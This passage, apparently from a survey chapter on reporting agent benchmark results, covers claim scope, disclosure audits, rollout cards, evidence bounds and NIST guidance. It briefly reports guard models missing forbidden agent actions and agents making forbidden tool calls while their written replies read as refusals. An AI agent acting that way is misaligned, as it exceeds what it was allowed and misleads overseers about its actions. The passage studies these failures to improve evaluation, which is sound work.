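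A claim about a benchmark result should state the operating conditions. Zhong and colleagues compared variants of a controller on web tasks under clean conditions and under moderate stress, and the order of the variants reversed in all 12 combinations that they could compare directly. The claim "this variant is better" would therefore be wrong without the words "under clean conditions".

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, a model that checks an agent's proposed actions against a company's rules, such as a $500 limit on bank transfers. They tested it on 187 scenarios from groups that also appeared in the training data and 67 from groups that didn't. They call the second set "out-of-domain" but note that all the scenarios come from the same collection of simulated environments, Agent World Model. In the second set, a forbidden action got past the guard in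 7.89% of the episodes that invited one. That figure describes new scenarios in a familiar collection, and the rate in a real company's systems could be quite different.

Shang and colleagues are similarly careful about their labels. In a blind review of 100 test episodes, the reviewer agreed with the reference labels on 98%, and they say that this measures agreement on the sample, not accuracy on the full test. The 7.89% should also be reported with the rule for selecting test cases. They kept a case only if an automatic rule-checker could reach a definite verdict and a person approved the label, so the figure leaves out cases too ambiguous for the checker, which may be harder for the guard as well.

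### What benchmark papers disclose

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist of Zhu and colleagues covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Under its 13 reporting criteria, developers should release the data and the harness, guard against contamination, and state which capability the benchmark targets and why its tasks measure it. If a flaw is unavoidable, they should describe what they did about it and estimate its effect on scores. They should also report statistical significance, explain how to interpret the results and compare them with suitable baselines.

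Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation, and none met all 13 reporting criteria. The first finding is more serious, because a reader has no reason to look for a weakness that isn't disclosed. A benchmark could miss one criterion and still have good documentation.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after they spent an afternoon reading and still couldn't reconcile two reported SWE-bench Verified scores or decide which to cite. The scores were for nominally the same model but differed by around ten points. The two reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had since been relabelled.

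They then scored twelve papers that had introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for older kinds of test such as exam questions and short programming problems. For each of five fields, a paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none:

| Field | Eight agent papers | Four older papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, task subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
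| Harness and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, and none gave a digest for its environment. Removing the harness field, which doesn't apply to the older papers, reduces the agent papers' average slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36. The gap between the agent papers and the older ones therefore comes from the other four fields, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field lowers the agent average.

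The audit covers only twelve papers, and one person scored them in a single pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three cells in their table of scores. They ask readers to treat the averages as "what these twelve papers do", not as an estimate for the whole literature. They also stress that they scored disclosure, not quality, so a paper with a score of 0.20 may describe a careful experiment. Since they read only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, the averages don't show how well later papers report results on those benchmarks.

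### Rollout cards

Even a detailed methods section lacks the information to answer questions its writers didn't anticipate. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) propose in *Rollout Cards* that researchers publish the full record of every episode along with the score. A rollout is what earlier sections called a trajectory. For a language-model agent, the record would include its messages, tool calls, files and errors.

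A rollout card adds to these records the reporting rule and a list of everything the rule ignored or excluded. The reporting rule is the procedure that turned the records into a score, including how it handled crashed runs. For the courier, if the rule adds up rewards, the card would list the state of the vase as ignored, so a reader would know that the return doesn't show whether the vase survived.

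Masters and colleagues applied different reporting rules to the same published outputs to see how much the scores changed. The largest change was 20.9 percentage points, on MLE-bench, where agents enter machine-learning competitions. The agents' entries passed 34.2% of the time when a pass meant beating the median competitor, but 13.3% when it required a gold medal. On τ-bench, using different graders changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

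On SWE-bench Verified, the score gap between two harnesses using GPT-4o depended on how missing answers were counted. SWE-agent submitted nothing on 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted nothing on 4. The gap is 15.6 points if missing answers count as failures and 13.3 points if the evaluator excludes them. Counting them as failures is useful for comparing how many tasks each system completes, while excluding them is useful for comparing how good the submitted answers are.

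Some scores are less sensitive. On two simpler tests, one of short programs and one of science questions, different rules moved scores by 1 point or less. The 20.9-point difference on MLE-bench comes from two openly different definitions of success, so a reader who knew which definition was used would not be misled. Readers are more likely to be misled when the rule is hidden in the code. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular software repositories for training and evaluating models. None showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the score, and most dropped some failures without a visible count.

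Complete records also let other researchers ask new questions without repeating the experiment. One benchmark had published labels for both what agents wrote and which tools they used. From these, Masters and colleagues found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 (about 21%) of the 4,855 cases where its written reply was safe. In nearly all of those 1,002 cases, "the agent refused the request" would have been a fair description of the text but wrong about what the agent did.

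The choice of which episode records to keep can affect the verdicts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes a test in which two AI judges, Codex and Claude, reviewed agents' episodes with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of Codex's verdicts and 13 of Claude's. Without them, each judge found about half as many of the cases in which the benchmark had wrongly failed an agent.

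A rollout card lets a reader try another rule on whatever the researcher published, but, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't stop the researcher from choosing the most flattering rule or publishing only some of the runs.

### Evidence bounds

Sometimes the surviving records don't show whether an episode succeeded. For example, an agent may report that it changed a phone's settings when nobody saved the phone's final state. Evaluators can report this uncertainty as a range. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* sorts completed episodes into three groups, according to whether the stored evidence supports success, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. *AgentEval* (2026) credits the resulting bounds to Gao and Zhou.

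Let N be the total number of episodes, P the number in which the evidence supports success, and U the number of undetermined ones. The success rate among these episodes lies in the range

[ P / N, (P + U) / N ].

The range runs from the success rate if every undetermined episode failed to the rate if every one succeeded. If the evidence supports success in 80 of 100 episodes, contradicts it in 15 and leaves 5 undetermined, the range is 80% to 85%. An evaluator who left out the 5 undetermined episodes would report 80/95, or 84.2%, which assumes that they succeeded at the same rate as the others. That assumption may be wrong if, for example, crashes both cause failures and destroy records.

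The range also limits comparisons. A second agent with 82 successes, 18 failures and complete records scores exactly 82%, but the evidence doesn't show which agent did better on these episodes.

An evidence bound describes only the episodes that ran, so unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't account for chance in which episodes those were. If the 100 episodes are independent, a cautious 95% interval for the agent's success rate would run from about 71% to 91%. The bound also assumes that the evaluator kept every episode. If the agent had failed another 20 episodes that the evaluator deleted, the true range would be 80/120 to 85/120, or 67% to 71%, and no one could tell from the remaining records.

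The project applied the method to five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Reported score | Evidence bound | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo (usefulness and security) | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| tau3-retail (shop tasks) | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld (linked applications) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| MiniWoB (short web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |

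On AndroidWorld, the reported 61.0% may be right, but half the records lack the evidence to confirm it. This is a fault in the record-keeping and isn't evidence for or against the agents. On AgentDojo, tau3-retail and MiniWoB, the reported score is above the top of the range because the stored evidence contradicts some of the reported successes. The score is 6 points too high on tau3-retail and less than 1 point too high on the other two. The results cover 100 cases for most of the benchmarks but only 41 for AndroidWorld, where cost limited the sample.

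### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on testing language models with benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft and invited comments until 31 March 2026. In a companion NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models for benchmark results. These models can estimate each question's difficulty and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, which helps evaluators decide whether to add questions or more attempts at each one.

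The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft in *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, name the aspects they exclude, and use that definition to limit their claims. Stating the exclusions in advance makes it harder to adjust the definition to fit the score. If evaluators refine the prompts or grading rules after seeing early results, they should record each change and its effect.

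The document covers automated tests of models. It leaves out how to interpret results, tests of agents, and tests of how models tend to behave, though it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, among other sources. It therefore gives someone evaluating a trained courier useful advice on running the test, but little on how to word a conclusion about what the score means.

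For the deployment claims in the claim table, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method for assessing AI systems' effects in the real world. An organisation starts from its goals, then combines several kinds of test to measure what matters for those goals. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, so its advice may still change.

### Would anyone read the caveats?

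A sceptic could still doubt that a scope statement helps. Journalists, customers and other researchers repeat the headline number, and few of them read the limitations section, so the statement might protect the author from criticism without changing what anyone believes.

The scope of a result is best stated in the claim itself, so that the claim stays accurate when someone quotes it alone. For example, "One trained courier broke no vases in 300 simulated trips" includes its limits, whereas "Our training method produces safe couriers" misleads anyone who doesn't also read the caveat on page 12.

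Benchmark maintainers can help in a similar way. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that a leaderboard show, beside each score, which details the team has disclosed, and that it group results that used the same tasks and harness. For two existing agent programs, they supply short additions that write most of these details to a file after each run. Once a team has installed one, disclosure takes almost no extra work per result.

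Software can automatically record the model's settings and the number of steps in a file, but a person still has to notice that readers will mistake a policy's habit of turning left for care with vases. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't know whether people will adopt their format, and they haven't tested whether readers would draw better conclusions from a leaderboard that uses it.

### The cost of rigorous experiments

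In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that reliable comparisons of learning algorithms often require too much computation to run. They ran eight standard algorithms in fourteen classic environments, about 334,000 times per combination, so they knew the true scores almost exactly. They then simulated 1,000 studies of each size by sampling from these runs, and counted how often the studies' 95% confidence intervals missed the true score.

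When every environment had equal weight, the intervals were reliable only with at least 100 training runs for each combination of algorithm and environment. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more runs per combination under a stricter weighting, which prevents an algorithm from winning because the chosen environments favour it. Many highly cited papers use one, three or five runs. If a training run takes ten hours, 100 runs for each of the 112 combinations would take one machine nearly 13 years.

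Narrowing a claim takes no extra computation. A researcher with three safe couriers can change "this training method is safe" to "all three couriers we trained were safe". Jordan and colleagues similarly advise researchers who can't do enough runs to soften their claims about which algorithm is best and present their results as examples of what can happen. The minimum of 100 runs applies to one common way of computing intervals for average scores across several environments. The exact bound for three safe runs out of three is valid, but at 63% it is too weak to be reassuring.

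The reply has two limits. Narrowing a claim requires no computation, but it can still put the author at a disadvantage, because a narrow claim may attract less attention than a bold one. And someone deciding whether to retrain the courier every week needs to know how often training goes wrong. "All three were safe" is an honest answer, but it leaves that person almost as uncertain as before.

Jordan and colleagues recommend spending more of the budget on experiments that examine how an algorithm works rather than which algorithm performs best. In their survey of reinforcement-learning papers from a major conference in 2022, 91% of the papers with experiments compared performance, while 35% ran an experiment on how an algorithm works. Researchers can run some of these experiments even if they can train only once. For example, with a single trained courier, the designer can move the vase and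 see whether the courier changes its route.
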